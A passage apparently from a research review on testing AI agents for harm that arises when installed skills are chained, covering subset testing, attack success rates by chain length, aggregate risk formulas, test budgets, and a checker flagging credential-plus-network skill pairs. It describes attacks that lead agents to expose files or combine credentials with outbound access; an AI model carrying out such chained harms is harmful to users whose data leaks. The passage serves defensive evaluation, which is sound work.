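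Testing every subset is feasible when there is only one chain to study. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 subsets of five agent components, including planning and memory, on ordinary question-answering and mathematics tasks. In every setting, a smaller subset did at least as well as the full set. Harm could follow the same pattern, so the most dangerous combination may be smaller than the full chain. With SCR-CapFlow's 150 cases and five trials per case, testing every subset of a three-skill chain would take 6,000 runs per backend, and a four-skill chain would take 12,000.

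#### Chain length

In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separately scored whether an agent formed a chain and whether the attack succeeded. They found that average ASR rose from 35.2% with two skills to 55.4% with three, then fell to 21.8% with six. They don't say whether chains of different lengths used the same tasks, and they report no single-skill or leave-one-out conditions, so length may not be the only cause of this pattern.

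A lower ASR per chain doesn't necessarily mean less risk overall, because longer chains are more numerous. Ten skills can form 90 ordered chains of two and 720 ordered chains of three. To approximate the chance that at least one possible chain causes harm, Xie and colleagues apply the formula for repeated attempts to the average risk per chain and the number of chains. If the average risk were 0.1% for both lengths, the total risk would be about 9% for chains of two and 51% for chains of three. Xie and colleagues caution that they use the formula to account for risk and don't claim that real failures are independent. It probably overstates the danger of a single task, because one task gives the agent a reason to follow only a few of the 720 chains.

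### When one failure is enough

A developer has good reason to skip most of these conditions. After a single exposure, the developer can require confirmation before any file becomes public, which works whether the pair, skill B or the request caused the exposure. Testing the extra conditions would delay this fix and use up runs that could find other failures.

With 1,000 runs, testers could try 200 pairs five times each in the composed condition, or 50 pairs five times each in four conditions. If 2% of pairs were dangerous, the first plan would include four dangerous pairs on average and the second only one. The first plan is better for a small team trying to find failures before release.

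This argument works for discovery, but some fixes depend on what caused the failure and how often it will happen. Separating skills A and B would not prevent the harm if B alone caused it, or if the request caused it, as SkillReact's control suggested for the models it tested. A broad restriction also has drawbacks, and a developer needs an estimate of the harm's size to weigh them against it.

Wang and colleagues propose a checker that would block any installation that completes a critical pattern and warn about less serious patterns. The most common critical pattern combines access to credentials with outbound network access. The auditor upheld only 5 of the 20 sampled matches for this pattern, and if that share held generally, about three quarters of its matches would be false alarms. Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 would form 45 pairs. About ten of those pairs would be flagged,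 but only about two would carry a real risk by the 4.05% projection.

Testers can do the broad search first, then add controls for the pairs where they find harm. If a search of 200 pairs turned up ten dangerous ones, running 100 new trials of each pair in each of four conditions would take 4,000 runs and cost about $3,500 at Yan and colleagues' prices. The testers could then estimate how much of the harm in each of the ten pairs came from the combination. To estimate the average effect across the registry, they would still need a random sample that included pairs in which the search found nothing.
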